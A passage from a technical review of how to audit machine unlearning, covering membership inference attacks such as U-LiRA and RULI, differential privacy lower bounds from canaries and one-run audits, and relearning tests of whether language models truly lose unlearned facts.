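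The comparison attack was the best of the population attacks tested, a simple classifier trained on the model's outputs. It had an advantage over U-LiRA because it was trained on labelled examples from the model it was attacking.

This attack's accuracy fell below 55% against the two best unlearning methods. One, SCRUB, pushes the model away from its old predictions on the forget set while keeping it close to them on other data. The other fine-tunes on the retain set while pushing many weights towards zero. U-LiRA's advantage over guessing was two to three times as large, so where this attack scored 55%, U-LiRA would score 60% to 65%.

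Before any unlearning, however, the population attack worked well, about as well as U-LiRA. An auditor who tested it on the original models would have found nothing wrong, and might then have taken its failure on the unlearned models as evidence that the data was gone.

This is probably because unlearning methods are designed to match averages. SCRUB, for example, stops when the model's accuracy on the forget set is close to its accuracy on similar unseen pictures. A population attack may then find little, even though results for individual pictures still miss the target. With every method, some pictures became easier to identify after unlearning. The same happened to many pictures in the retain set, nearly 70% of them under the worst method. In the letters example, these would belong to patients who never asked for deletion.

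An attack can also fail on one example in one model because of chance in training. For one picture, Hayes and colleagues made 100 unlearned models that differed only in the order of the training data. U-LiRA gave an average membership probability above 0.9, but for ten of the models it still classified the picture as never seen.

Their language model experiment used Google's PaLM 2. They fine-tuned it on 1,000 ordinary prompts and answers plus 300 invented ones: 100 random strings, 100 private facts such as a named person's salary, and 100 false or adversarial answers. The model learned to recite all 300. They then tried to unlearn each group of 100 with two simple methods. U-LiRA's accuracy mostly stayed above 80%, except on the random strings, and the population attack did much worse. Training the shadow models was practical because each started from the same pretrained model and needed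 only a short fine-tuning run.

U-LiRA's high accuracy on PaLM 2 refutes the claim that unlearned and clean models are indistinguishable, but it doesn't quite show that the salaries were still in the model. The clean models in this experiment had not gone through any unlearning, so U-LiRA could pick up any change that unlearning causes, including general damage. Fine-tuning tests are the way to check whether the model still holds the facts.

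### Where U-LiRA itself falls short

Naderloui, Yan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Rectifying Privacy and Efficacy Measurements in Machine Unlearning* that U-LiRA also understates leakage. Their attack, RULI, takes its "never seen" scores from models that have unlearned *other* data, so general effects of unlearning appear on both sides of the comparison and largely cancel out. The CIFAR-10 experiment had already done this, although U-LiRA as written does not. RULI also fits smoothed histograms instead of normal curves.

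The biggest change is in which examples it attacks. Most pictures leave only a weak trace, so a random sample contains few that are at serious risk. Naderloui and colleagues first ran an ordinary membership inference attack on models before unlearning. They picked 600 vulnerable pictures, which it identified easily, and put them in the forget set with 600 that it could hardly identify. They then measured leakage on the vulnerable ones alone. Power at a 1% false positive rate was as follows, where guessing would give 1%:

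| Attack | Pictures attacked | Against SCRUB | Against the sparsity method |
|---|---|---|---|
| U-LiRA | Random, from one class | 1.13% | 0.5% |
| RULI | Random, from one class | 1.7% | 1.37% |
| U-LiRA | Vulnerable | 8.6% | 1.6% |
| RULI | Vulnerable | 11.8% | 1.4% |

Against SCRUB, the full RULI attack has about ten times the power of U-LiRA in its original setting, but most of the gain comes from choosing vulnerable pictures. Given the same pictures, U-LiRA does almost as well, and against the sparsity method it does slightly better. The U-LiRA figures also come from Naderloui and colleagues' reimplementation, not the original code. So the table is good evidence that auditors should attack the most memorable examples, and weaker evidence that RULI's statistics are better. An auditor of the letters who does this should say so, because power measured on the most exposed patients isn't the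 average for all 1,000.

RULI seems to need less compute than U-LiRA. For 1,200 examples with 30 unlearned shadow models each, Naderloui and colleagues report that RULI takes 36 times as much compute as training a single shadow model, while U-LiRA takes about 270 times as much. They still doubt that per-example attacks are practical for production-scale language models.

They also ran a separate test of whether unlearned models match retrained ones. For the sparsity method, this test had a power of 23.3% at a 1% false positive rate, although the privacy attack had found almost nothing. A more ordinary explanation than hidden data is that the sparsity method did a lot of collateral damage, which the test can also detect because it compares models that went through unlearning with models that didn't. The sparsity method's models classified only 45% of the vulnerable pictures in the *retain*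 set correctly, compared with 96% for retrained models. Such damage can make an unlearned model distinguishable from a retrained one even if none of the deleted data remains.

### When unlearning goes too far

Many unlearning methods raise the model's loss on the forget set, and they can raise it above what a clean model would have. This is called *over-unlearning*. If the loss on a letter is far higher than any clean model's would be, that loss is itself a trace. It may not reveal the letter's contents, but it suggests that the letter was in the training data and that someone wanted it removed.

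A one-sided attack, which treats only low loss as a sign of membership, will miss the trace left by over-unlearning. Suppose a membership score has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 in clean models, and over-unlearning moves the mean to −3. An auditor who reports a trace only for scores above 1.645 has a false positive rate of 5% and almost no power, so the attack reports a trace less often when there is one than when there isn't. If the auditor instead reports a trace for scores above 1.96 or below −1.96, the false positive rate is still 5%, but the power is 85%.

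U-LiRA can detect over-unlearning because its shadow models go through the same unlearning procedure, so their scores show whether the procedure raises or lowers each example's score. In the PaLM 2 experiment, after two passes of unlearning, the random strings' scores overlapped with those of clean models and U-LiRA's accuracy dropped sharply. Further passes moved the scores beyond the clean models' range in the opposite direction, and by the tenth pass the attack worked as well as it had before unlearning.

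As a remedy, Hayes and colleagues tried to stop unlearning each string when its loss reached the clean average, but the losses of many strings kept rising because the model was still unlearning the others. U-LiRA was still right more than 75% of the time.

*UNO* uses a one-sided membership inference attack on image generators. The attack compares the model's losses on training and unseen images of the forgotten class, and treats lower loss as a sign of membership. After unlearning with the paper's main method, the attack's AUC was 0.48 for handwritten 1s and 0.50 for male faces, where 0.5 is guessing.

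But the attack also scored 0.48 and 0.50 on the *original* models, which had certainly trained on these images. Since it could not detect the data when it was known to be there, its failure after unlearning is almost no evidence of removal. For the faces, relearning did point to a remaining trace. *UNO* concludes from the loss attack only that unlearning did not make the models more exposed to it. The results support this to within a few percentage points for digits and faces, but they provide little support for the paper's third dataset, where each class had only 50 unseen images and the 95% interval for the AUC ran from roughly 0.43 to 0.65.

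One of the other unlearning methods gave an AUC of 0.467 on the handwritten 1s, with an interval entirely below 0.5. The forgotten training images had slightly higher losses than the unseen ones. The method might have over-unlearned them, or the unseen 1s might be easier to draw. Scoring the same images in a retrained model would help distinguish these explanations.

### Are unlearned examples a third kind?

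Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *SMI*, argue that even a strong membership inference attack can be the wrong test of unlearning. An ordinary attack learns to separate training examples from examples the model never saw. Unlearned examples belong to neither group, because unlearning has actively pushed the model away from them. The attack has no third category, so on their view it may sort unlearned examples with the never-seen ones even if the model has not forgotten them.

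This is right as a warning, and over-unlearning is the clearest case. Sun and colleagues' theorem sets an upper limit on an attack's error in an audit. The limit is the sum of the attack's error on its own training data, a term for limited sampling, and a term that grows with the difference between the examples it trained on and the examples it audits. A greater difference allows more error, but the theorem doesn't show that any error occurs or that it favours the developer. It therefore doesn't support their claim to have proved that the mismatch is unavoidable and makes audits systematically optimistic.

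The argument is also much weaker against U-LiRA and RULI, which learn from examples that have been through unlearning. It applies mainly to attacks that auditors borrow unchanged from ordinary privacy research.

The paper's main experiment doesn't test the argument either. It uses models retrained without the forget set, so they never saw the "unlearned" examples, and a perfect audit would classify 100% of them as forgotten. In the six main settings, RULI classified 73% to 90% of them as forgotten, and the best version of the new method estimated 90% to 94%. These errors all overstate the trace, whereas the argument is about errors that hide one.

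The new method, also called SMI, is interesting because it is fast. It uses the model's internal features to estimate what mixture of training and never-seen examples would best reproduce the forget set. This takes about four seconds, compared with about 41 minutes to train one shadow model. However, SMI needs around 20 examples per class and is weak on individual examples. It also assumes that unlearned examples lie between training and never-seen examples, which over-unlearned examples do not. For models unlearned with SCRUB, it estimated that 62% to 78% of the examples were forgotten, well below its estimates for retrained models. This is evidence that the SCRUB models differ from retrained ones, though nobody knows the true percentages.

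### Testing the forget set as a group

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearning Evaluation Through Subset Statistical Independence*, also avoid shadow models. They reason that examples used to train the same model leave a common trace in it. They take a group of examples from the forget set, split it into random halves, and measure the dependence between the model's activations on the two halves. They repeat this 200 times, reshuffling one half each time, and do the same for a group known to be in the training data and a group known not to be. The forget group passes if its values are closer to those of the never-seen group than to those of the training group.

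The test has several requirements:

- The forget set should be a random sample of the training data. The company's letters are not, and their similarity to one another could affect the result.
- The auditor needs comparable reference groups whose status is certain.
- Groups should contain hundreds of examples or more. In one setting, the F1 score, which combines two kinds of accuracy, rose from 0.61 with 400 examples to 0.82 with 2,000.
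- The model should be well trained. In another setting, F1 was 0.69 a tenth of the way through training and 0.95 near the end.

The paper's mathematical argument for the test doesn't hold up. It removes several terms on the grounds that examples drawn from the two halves are independent, but the same reasoning would also remove the term it keeps. The test also pairs the halves at random, so its values can depend only on how the activations are arranged within each half. It may therefore be detecting that training examples cluster differently rather than that they depend on one another.

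The test could still be useful, but the case for it is empirical. In one comparison on CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues set it beside a simple attack based on the model's confidence:

| Model | Success rate of the confidence attack | Groups that pass the subset test |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 0.30 | 87% |
| Unlearned by random relabelling | 0.29 | 84% |
| Unlearned with SalUn | 0.29 | 52% |
| Unlearned with Unroll | 0.30 | 3% |

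All three unlearning methods look as good as retraining under the confidence attack, but the subset test indicates that Unroll has removed almost nothing. Although 13% of groups fail the test even in retrained models, that can't explain a drop in the pass rate from 87% to 3%. Like any group measure, the test could still pass a forget set in which 20 letters out of 1,000 are fully exposed.

### When a cheap attack is good enough

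It makes sense to start with an attack that needs little compute. If a loss threshold already separates the letters from letters that were never in the training data, the claim that the two are indistinguishable is false, and there is no need to train shadow models. It is harder to decide whether the failure of such a simple attack is ever worth reporting.

One argument for using attacks that take little compute is that they can still rank unlearning methods. Hayes and colleagues found that their population attack ranked the methods similarly to U-LiRA, and suggest that it may be enough to tell which of two methods is better. A researcher comparing 30 variants can reasonably use it to discard the worst.

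Ranking methods with a low-compute attack works only if the attack has enough power to separate them, which the confidence attack in the table above did not. It also fails if some methods over-unlearn, because a one-sided attack will rank the method that over-unlearns most as the best. A developer who tunes a method until the attack fails has selected for whatever that attack misses. The choice of summary statistic can also matter. When Naderloui and colleagues attacked vulnerable pictures, RULI was right about 68% of the time against both SCRUB and a method based on gradient ascent, but at a 1% false positive rate its power was 8.5% against SCRUB and 22.8% against the gradient ascent method. And a ranking never shows that the best method is good enough, which is what the patients want to know.

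The other defence of using a simple attack is that a real attacker may not be able to manage anything stronger. U-LiRA assumes an attacker who knows the training and unlearning procedures and can train on similar data, and Hayes and colleagues accept that this may be unrealistic in most settings. A stranger with an account on the company's chatbot may see only the model's answers, and testing against U-LiRA would then exaggerate the risk from that person.

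This defence holds when the claim is explicitly limited to such an attacker, provided the auditor has shown that the low-resource attack works when a trace is present. The auditor should also test the most memorable letters, as someone looking for a particular patient might. The defence does not hold for a claim that the model is indistinguishable from a retrained one, because that claim covers every attack. It also fails if the company publishes the weights, or if the possible attackers include an insider who knows the training recipe.

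## Turning attack errors into a privacy bound

Any attack produces counts of right and wrong answers. An auditor can use differential privacy to convert those counts into a lower bound on epsilon, then compare that bound with the epsilon a developer promises. A bound above the promised value shows, with stated confidence, that the promise is false. A failed attack gives a bound of zero, which is much harder to interpret.

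### From error rates to epsilon

The standard definition of unlearning uses the inequality from (ε, δ)-differential privacy, which applies it to models trained with and without any one example. The usual way to achieve differential privacy is DP-SGD, which limits each example's effect on each training step and adds random noise to the step.

In that inequality, let R be the set of models for which an attack reports a trace. The probability that a model trained with the example is in R is then the attack's power, and the probability for a model trained without it is the false positive rate, so

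power ≤ e^ε · (false positive rate) + δ.

Since R can be any set, this limits every attack. With ε = 1 and δ = 0, an attack with a false positive rate of 1% has a power of at most 2.7%. At ε = 8, e^ε is about 3,000, and an attack could have a power of 30% at a false positive rate of only 0.01%. Swapping the two models gives a second limit, which matters for attacks that are good at recognising non-members:

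1 − (false positive rate) ≤ e^ε · (false negative rate) + δ.

An audit uses these inequalities in reverse. It takes the error rates of an attack and asks how small ε could be. The auditor works with a *canary*, an example planted in the training data to test whether it leaves a trace:

1. Write a canary, such as an invented letter that is unlike any real one.
2. Flip a coin to decide whether the canary goes into the training data, and train a model. Repeat this many times, with a new coin flip for each run.
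3. Run the attack on every model. Count the false positives among the models trained without the canary and the false negatives among the others.
4. Compute an upper confidence limit for each error rate. The exact (Clopper-Pearson) limit is the rate at which so few errors would have a probability of only 2.5%.
5. Put the limits into the two inequalities and solve each for ε. The larger answer is the smallest epsilon consistent with the results.

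*Auditing Differentially Private Machine Learning* (2020) splits the permitted 5% chance of error equally between the two rates, so both limits hold simultaneously with 95% confidence. *Tight Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning* (2023) describes the same method.

Suppose an auditor trains 1,000 models with the canary and 1,000 without it, and uses the score with μ = 2 from the earlier comparison of strong and weak scores. The attack reports a trace in 640 of the models with the canary and 50 of those without. The confidence limits put the power at 60.9% or more and the false positive rate at 6.5% or less. The ratio of these two limits is about 9.3, so ε is at least 2.2.

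With the weak score (μ = 0.2), the attack would report a trace in about 74 models with the canary and 50 without. The limits are now a power of at least 5.9% and a false positive rate of at most 6.5%. Their ratio is below 1, so its logarithm is negative and the audit returns a lower bound of zero for ε. *Tight Privacy Audit in One Run* (Xiang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) includes this floor in its formula because ε can't be negative. A lower bound of zero holds for every training procedure, including one that ignores its training data and one that publishes all of it.

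An attack can look strong and still give a lower bound of zero on ε. Suppose it flags 11 of the 1,000 models trained with the canary and one of the 1,000 trained without it. The ratio of 11 suggests an ε of 2.4, but the power could be as low as 0.55% and the false positive rate as high as 0.56%, which would put the ratio below 1. *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (Modi, Balaji and colleagues, 2026) shows that using more models doesn't help if the two counts stay the same, because both limits shrink together.

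### The most an audit could have returned

Before reading anything into a low bound, it is worth calculating what a perfect attack would have returned. Suppose the attack makes no mistakes on 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members, where each member is a model trained with the canary. The upper limit u on each error rate solves (1 − u)^1000 = 0.025, which gives u = 0.37%. With δ = 0, the bound is

ln(0.9963 / 0.0037) ≈ 5.6.

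A procedure that published its whole training set would get this result, even though it is not differentially private for any finite ε. The audit therefore could not disprove a developer's claim of ε = 8, however badly the model leaked.

With n members and n non-members, the highest possible bound on ε is roughly ln(n/3.7). Raising that limit by 1 takes about 2.7 times as many training runs, so an audit that could return a bound of 10 would need about 81,000 of each kind. Modi and colleagues find the same logarithmic growth in bounds calculated without confidence limits.

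### Auditing with one training run

Few developers can afford to train a large model twice for an audit, let alone 2,000 times. *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run* (Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski, 2023) instead uses many canaries in a single run. The auditor flips a separate coin for each canary, trains one model on those that came up heads, and gives every canary a score. The auditor then guesses that the highest-scoring canaries were in the training data and the lowest-scoring ones were not, and can abstain on the rest.

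Differential privacy limits how often these guesses can be right. Before the auditor sees the model, the odds that a canary was included are even. If δ = 0, seeing the model can multiply the odds by at most e^ε, so a guess is right with probability at most

e^ε / (1 + e^ε),

which is 73% at ε = 1 and 95% at ε = 3.

All the canaries share one model, so the guesses may depend on one another, but the usual confidence limits assume that they don't. Auditors had already been attacking many examples at once without a proof that this was valid, and Steinke and colleagues supplied one. The limit on each guess's accuracy holds even for someone who knows the other coin flips, so a high number of correct guesses is never more likely than it would be with independent guesses at the maximum accuracy. If δ is above zero, the bound on this probability gains a small extra term.

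Suppose an auditor makes 100 guesses and all are right. At an accuracy of 97.05%, this would happen 5% of the time, so the accuracy limit must be at least 97.05% with 95% confidence. That gives an ε of at least ln(0.9705/0.0295), or about 3.5. One wrong guess would reduce the bound to 3.0. The highest bounds for the two designs are similar, but the one-run audit trains a single model:

| Number with no mistakes | Many runs: this many members and as many non-members | One run: this many guesses |
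|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.3 | 3.5 |
| 1,000 | 5.6 | 5.8 |
| 10,000 | 7.9 | 8.1 |

The company with the patients' letters could have prepared for such an audit by writing 2,000 invented letters, flipping a coin for each one to decide whether to train on it, and later unlearning the ones it used along with the real letters. If an auditor then guessed whether each invented letter had been used and was right about 1,010 of the 2,000, the bound would be zero, as it would for any total below 1,038. But if the auditor had planned to make only the ten most confident guesses, and all ten were right, the bound would be about 1.05.

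A variant from 2024 raises the highest bound the audit can give. As *Enhancing One-run Privacy Auditing with Quantile Regression-Based Membership Inference* (2025) describes it, the auditor arranges the canaries in sets of K, trains on one from each set, and guesses which one was used. This makes it harder to guess right by luck. If ε limits the effect of swapping one canary for another, 100 correct guesses out of 100 with sets of ten give a bound of about 5.7.

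In practice, the lower bounds from one-run audits fall well below the proven upper bounds. Steinke and colleagues audited an image classifier trained with DP-SGD, with a proven ε of at most 4. They got a lower bound of 1.8, even though their auditor could see every intermediate step of training.

Part of this gap comes from the analysis. Steinke and colleagues' limit has to hold for every procedure with a given ε, including the leakiest, which would output the result of each coin flip but give the wrong result with a fixed probability. DP-SGD adds Gaussian noise, and most of its outputs reveal much less than the worst ones do. Newer audits therefore assume a trade-off curve and calculate how many correct guesses a procedure with that curve would allow. Xiang and colleagues also account for the auditor's choice to keep only the most confident guesses, and report bounds that match the true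 value for procedures that add Gaussian noise.

Agrawal, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Let's Ask Gauss*, use the canaries' actual scores instead of reducing them to yes-or-no guesses. They fit one normal curve to the scores of included canaries and another to the scores of excluded ones, then compute ε from the two curves. For an image classifier with a proven ε of 8, the bounds were about 3.3 with Steinke and colleagues' analysis, 4.7 with an earlier method based on trade-off curves, and 6.7 with the fitted curves.

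A lower bound of 6.7 and a proven upper limit of 8 leave little doubt about the true value. But the bound of 6.7 needs more assumptions than the bound of 3.3. The scores have to be close to normally distributed, and the other training data must not push the model in the direction that the auditor uses to detect a canary. Agrawal and colleagues prove that the normal approximation improves with the number of training steps, and they check the other condition by experiment. Their auditor also sees every noisy step of training, so the result doesn't apply to someone who only has the finished model.

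### Three leaky algorithms that pass

Better statistics can't close the whole gap. In *How Well Can Differential Privacy Be Audited in One Run?*, Keinan, Shenfeld and Ligett (2026) show this with three toy algorithms that don't satisfy differential privacy for any finite ε when δ = 0, yet for which even the best possible one-run auditor can do little better than guess at random.

"Name and Shame" picks one training example at random and publishes it. With 2,000 canaries and no other data, the auditor learns that one canary was included and has to guess about the other 1,999, so its accuracy averages about 50.03%. Abstaining on the others doesn't help, because a single correct guess could easily be luck. Even if every guess is correct, the auditor needs at least five to get a bound above zero at 95% confidence.

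The real counterpart is a model that memorises a handful of examples and little else. If it exposed 20 canaries and the auditor could tell which 20, guessing on only those would give a bound of 1.8. An auditor who had to guess on all 2,000 would expect 1,010 correct answers and a bound of zero. This is perhaps the most worrying of the three cases for the patients, because the few who are exposed lose all their privacy and the audit barely detects it.

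The "All or Nothing" algorithm publishes the entire training set with some probability p and otherwise publishes nothing. If p is 1%, an audit finds everything in one run out of 100 on average and nothing in the rest, so the best average accuracy is 50.5%. A training pipeline whose noise generator occasionally fails would behave like this. Keinan and colleagues point out that any audit with few runs can miss such rare failures. How much this matters depends on the claim. If the company trains one model and that run published nothing, its patients are safe from this particular leak, but the company has learned almost nothing about whether its next run will publish their data.

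These two algorithms also show what δ permits. All or Nothing satisfies the definition with ε = 0 and δ = p. Name and Shame satisfies it with ε = 0 and δ = 1/n, where n is the number of training examples. A developer who trains on 100,000 records and promises δ = 0.00001 could therefore publish one of them at random without breaking that promise. To rule this out, δ should be far smaller than 1/n.

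A small δ would not help with the third algorithm, "XOR", which publishes only whether the number of included canaries is odd or even. Someone who knows about every canary but one can work out whether the last was included, and differential privacy is meant to protect against such a person. The one-run auditor knows none of the coin flips, so with two or more canaries, learning "odd" or "even" leaves the probability that any given canary was included at exactly 50%.

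XOR represents the case where training mixes the effects of many examples and the attacker already knows most of the data. An employee who assembled the letters might know that much. DP-SGD does some of this mixing, because each step adds up the effects of a batch of examples. One remedy is to have each canary affect its own weight in the model, so that canaries don't interfere with each other. But this limits the number of canaries to the number of weights, and the auditor must be able to insert artificial updates into training.

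Keinan and colleagues tested this on a small DP-SGD procedure with 1,000 weights and an ε of 2. An auditor who made 100 guesses got an average bound of 0.49 with one canary per weight and 0.62 with eight, because more canaries gave more chances for a confident guess. With many more canaries, interference outweighed this benefit. The number of guesses did not keep these bounds below 2, since 100 perfect guesses would have given 3.5. They also propose telling the auditor the right answer after each guess, which supplies some of a well-informed attacker's knowledge. For a variant of XOR, the audit fails completely without this feedback but finds the true ε with it.

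### Filtering out the canaries

In August 2026, Modi and colleagues showed that a developer can lower the audited ε to about zero without changing the proven ε. Accurate models trained with DP-SGD have tended to need a large proven ε, about 8 for over 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10. An ε of 8 allows probabilities to differ by a factor of about 3,000, which is not very reassuring, so Modi and colleagues propose lowering the audited ε as a separate goal.

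Their method adds a filter to DP-SGD. After each pass through the data, it ranks the training examples by how strongly each one affects the model's weights, and drops the top few in each class from the rest of training. In the main image experiments, this removed 8% to 10% of the training set. The canary was a blank image, which affects the weights strongly because it looks like nothing else in its class.

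For a handwritten-digit classifier with a proven ε of 10, the audited value fell from 3.71 to 0, and accuracy on new images fell from 98.6% to 97.9%. The audited value was also about zero in almost every setting for the larger of two CIFAR-10 models. The filter worked less well in some other cases. For example, when the canary was a real digit with a wrong label, the value fell from 2.45 to 0.69.

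The proven bound stays the same because two datasets that differ only in the canary still differ in just one example after each loses its five highest-ranked examples. The standard proof needs only that. If the canary isn't one of the five, it remains the only difference. If it is, the other dataset loses another example in its place, and that example becomes the only difference. This works because each example is ranked by a score computed from only that example and the current model.

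Modi and colleagues accept two readings of the result. Either the filtered training leaks less than the proof allows, or current audits have a blind spot. Both may be true, for different examples. For examples like the canary, leakage very probably did fall, since the model stopped training on them. The filter might protect a letter about a very rare disease in the same way. But once the canary has been filtered out, testing it reveals little about the letters that stay in the training data. In a one-run audit with 500 mislabelled images, the filter removed about 75% of the canaries.

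They looked for leakage among the remaining examples by testing every ordinary training image of a digit. Even the most exposed image gave a much lower value than the canary had given without the filter. They also tried to design a canary that would escape the filter, but the filter still caught their best attempts, on average within the first 17 of 100 passes. Both tests are also failed attacks, though they were better targeted than the original audit.

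Attackers who could control the training updates directly did much better. One planted 500 identical updates just below the filter's cutoff, and the audited value was 27 with or without the filter. Another planted two groups of updates that cancelled each other out. The filter removed one group and exposed the other, which raised the value from 4.4 to 27. The filter can therefore make leakage worse against a strong enough attacker. These values measure the effect of a whole group of canaries, so they can exceed the proven limit of 10 for a single example without contradicting it.

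Modi and colleagues reply that developers can usually rule out such attackers by computing the updates themselves and publishing only the final model. They tried to reproduce the cancelling attack with planted training data and failed. They see an audited epsilon as a measure of how vulnerable a model is to a current set of representative attacks, given what a realistic attacker can do. They expect the value to rise as researchers invent better attacks, and they hope that publishing it will encourage that research.

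This measure is reasonable for a claim about a stated attacker, but not for a claim about every attack. It also creates an incentive to defeat the audit, and a filter that removes unusual examples is well suited to defeating audits that plant such examples.

The reported values also depend on the statistical method. Modi and colleagues trained 200 models with the canary and 200 without, so a formal audit could have returned at most about 4.0. For their main figures, they used two shortcuts that are common in this research. They chose the best cutoff on the same models they used to measure its error rates, and they assumed a Gaussian trade-off curve. Both shortcuts tend to inflate the audited value, so a result of zero is stronger with them than without. But when they chose the cutoff on separate models and used exact limits, the digit classifier without the filter scored only 0.07 to 0.67,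 depending on how they divided the models. For the smaller CIFAR-10 model with a proven ε of 10, these stricter bounds were zero with and without the filter, so they could not show any improvement.

### When nobody randomised membership

All of these audits use coin flips to decide which canaries to include. Included and excluded canaries therefore differ only by chance, so anything that separates them must come through the model. The original letters audit had no coin flips, because the company's records determined which letters were in the training data and the auditor found 1,000 others that looked similar.

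Suppose the training letters date from before 2020 and the comparison letters from after 2023. A program could sort many of them correctly by looking for mentions of recent drugs, without consulting the model. If it got 1,200 of the 2,000 right, the one-run formula would return an ε of at least 0.33, even if the model had never seen any of the letters. *Privacy Auditing with Zero (0) Training Run* (Cebere, Bleistein and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point with books from those two periods. Differences in topic or style can have the same effect. An auditor can check for this with a *blind baseline*, a classifier that uses the texts but not the model. If the blind baseline does as well as the attack, the attack's success is not evidence of a trace.

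These differences can also hide a trace. Suppose training on the old letters lowered the model's loss on them by 0.2, but their old-fashioned wording raised it by 0.2 compared with the new letters. The average loss would then be the same for both groups, and an attack based on loss would detect nothing. A blind baseline would show that the two groups differ, but not how large the hidden trace is.

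Cebere and colleagues propose a "zero-run" audit for people who cannot control training, such as a regulator examining a finished model. The auditor needs one set of examples known to be in the training data and another known not to be. The method replaces the coin with each example's *propensity score*, the probability that it is a member given its content alone. If a letter's wording makes it 90% likely to be a member, an auditor can guess "member" with 90% accuracy without using the model. With ε = 1, the model could raise that accuracy to at most 96%, so only accuracy above that level would be evidence of a larger ε.

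Cebere and colleagues offer two corrections based on these scores. One treats the difference between the groups as a separate leak and removes its effect from the total. The other adjusts each guess individually and gives tighter bounds. The researchers obtained bounds above zero on an image classifier and a small language model, using artificial images and text as the non-members.

The method replaces randomisation with assumptions that are harder to check. It assumes that each example and its membership status are drawn together, independently of the other examples and from the same distribution, which may not hold for letters from a single clinic. It also needs accurate propensity scores, which the auditor has to estimate. Cebere and colleagues include the uncertainty of these estimates in their bounds and provide a test for rejecting bad ones, but if a classifier misses some difference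 between members and non-members, part of that difference could still affect the result.

The two groups must also overlap. If every letter reveals its date, and all the old letters are members and all the new ones are not, then every propensity score is 0 or 1. The model's outputs can't improve on those scores, so the corrected bound is zero whatever the model learned. The company could have avoided all these problems by holding back a random half of its letters before training, but the auditor can't randomize membership once the model has been trained.

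## Testing whether knowledge was removed or only suppressed

A privacy audit looks for traces of particular training examples, but the patients may care more about whether the model still holds the facts in their letters. The company could test this with four-option questions about the letters, such as which drug a named patient takes. Suppose the model gets 70% right before unlearning and 26% after, which is about what guessing would give.

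A model that had lost the facts (*removal*) would score about 25%, but so would a model that still held them and had learned not to use them (*suppression*). A developer who keeps unlearning until the score reaches 25% will end up near that score either way, so the score is almost no evidence about which one occurred.

*Relearning tests* are meant to distinguish removal from suppression by briefly fine-tuning the unlearned model and then repeating the questions. If the facts were only suppressed, a little fine-tuning may undo the suppression for all of them at once. The model has to relearn each removed fact from text that contains it.

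Feng and colleagues cite an experiment on the biology part of WMDP, a public multiple-choice benchmark used as a proxy for knowledge that could help someone build a weapon. Unlearning lowered a model's score from 64.4% to 29.9%, but fine-tuning it on five texts from the retain set raised the score to 62.4%. Five texts can't contain the answers to more than a thousand questions, so most of the knowledge must still have been in the weights.

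### Fine-tuning on some facts and testing on others

Longer fine-tuning gives hidden knowledge more chance to return, but it also gives the model more chance to learn the answers from the new text. Deeb and Roger designed their test to keep these apart:

1. Collect facts that are independent of one another, so that knowing some of them doesn't help anyone guess the rest.
2. Unlearn all of them.
3. Split them at random into two groups, T and V.
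4. Fine-tune the unlearned model on T.
5. Ask it about V.

To test for knowledge of the letters, an auditor could fine-tune the model on questions about 800 patients and then ask it about the other 200. One patient's prescription doesn't help predict another's, so any improvement on the 200 should come from knowledge already in the weights. The developer applied the same unlearning to both groups, so undoing it for one may undo it for the other.

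Deeb and Roger tried this on a version of Meta's Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, using 628 questions in T and 157 in V. The facts included the dates of twentieth-century events and a version of WMDP with the overlapping questions taken out. They summarised the results as

recovery rate = (unlearned model's accuracy on V after fine-tuning) / (original model's accuracy on V after the same fine-tuning).

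The original model gets the fine-tuning too, because practice with the question format could raise its score as well.

The recovery rate for pretrained knowledge was at least 88% with three quite different unlearning methods. One raised the model's loss on the forget set, one trained the model on wrong answers, and one, called RMU, disrupted the model's internal activity on hazardous text. Even applying RMU to the dates so aggressively that accuracy on the *retain* questions fell to 25% did not stop fine-tuning from bringing the forgotten dates back.

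The recovery rate includes correct guesses, so a rate of 88% doesn't mean that 88% of the knowledge survived. If the original model scores 70% after fine-tuning, a model that knows nothing and scores 25% by guessing has a recovery rate of 25/70, or 36%.

This matters for the one set of facts that Deeb and Roger added by fine-tuning, invented names paired with random birth years. RMU's recovery rate was again high, but the other two methods' rates were below 35%. Since the original model can't score above 100%, the models they produced must have scored below 35% on V. A model that had never seen the birthdays reached 31.2% after the same treatment, and each score is uncertain by up to about 5.5 points. So the test could not distinguish these two unlearned models from a clean one.

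Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning changes a model only superficially, which makes the changes easy to reverse. This is a guess, since they have only one data set whose facts were added by fine-tuning, but it is worrying for auditors. Many unlearning benchmarks add facts by fine-tuning and then remove them, so good results there may not carry over to pretraining data. Canaries that a company plants late in training could mislead for the same reason.

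The test can also miss knowledge that is still there. If a method hid each fact in a different part of the network, undoing the hiding for T might do nothing for V. The result also depends on the fine-tuning settings. Against a method designed to resist fine-tuning, Deeb and Roger had to try many settings before the model scored as well as the fine-tuned original. They acknowledge that their test can't guarantee removal. It also doesn't work for skills such as programming, which nobody can split into two independent halves.

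### What newer methods change

Unlearning methods from 2026 do better on this test, at least in some hands. Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, applied it to methods that push a model's internal activity away from what it was on the forget set. Ordinary versions mostly change the few directions in which that activity varies most, and fine-tuning quickly reverses changes there. The more robust version concentrates its changes in the remaining directions. These are the accuracies on V for one such method:

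| Knowledge | Original model | Plain method, before and after fine-tuning | Robust version, before and after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology | 64.0% | 29.9%, 58.8% | 22.8%, 26.4% |
| WMDP cybersecurity | 57.6% | 27.3%, 55.8% | 25.9%, 31.6% |
| Dates of events | 68.4% | 27.0%, 51.5% | 25.9%, 30.9% |

The robust version barely affected general knowledge. The score on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, was within about 1.5 points of the original in all three cases.

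The biology result, close to chance after fine-tuning, is hard to dismiss as evidence of removal, but the theory behind the method suggests that the knowledge could still be there and take longer to return than the test allowed. According to Xiao and colleagues, the share of a change along a given direction that fine-tuning reverses after T steps is roughly 1 − e^(−cσ²T), where σ² is the variance of the model's activity in that direction and c is a constant. A direction with a hundredth of the variance would therefore take a hundred times as many steps to recover. They also argue that the fine-tuning signals in these low-variance directions average out, so even unlimited steps might not restore them. Both arguments rely on a simplified linear model of training.

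Xiao and colleagues also leave out the original model's score after the same fine-tuning, so readers can't compute a recovery rate from their table. They give no score for a clean reference either, so the six or seven points above chance on cybersecurity and dates could come from leftover knowledge or from practice with the format.

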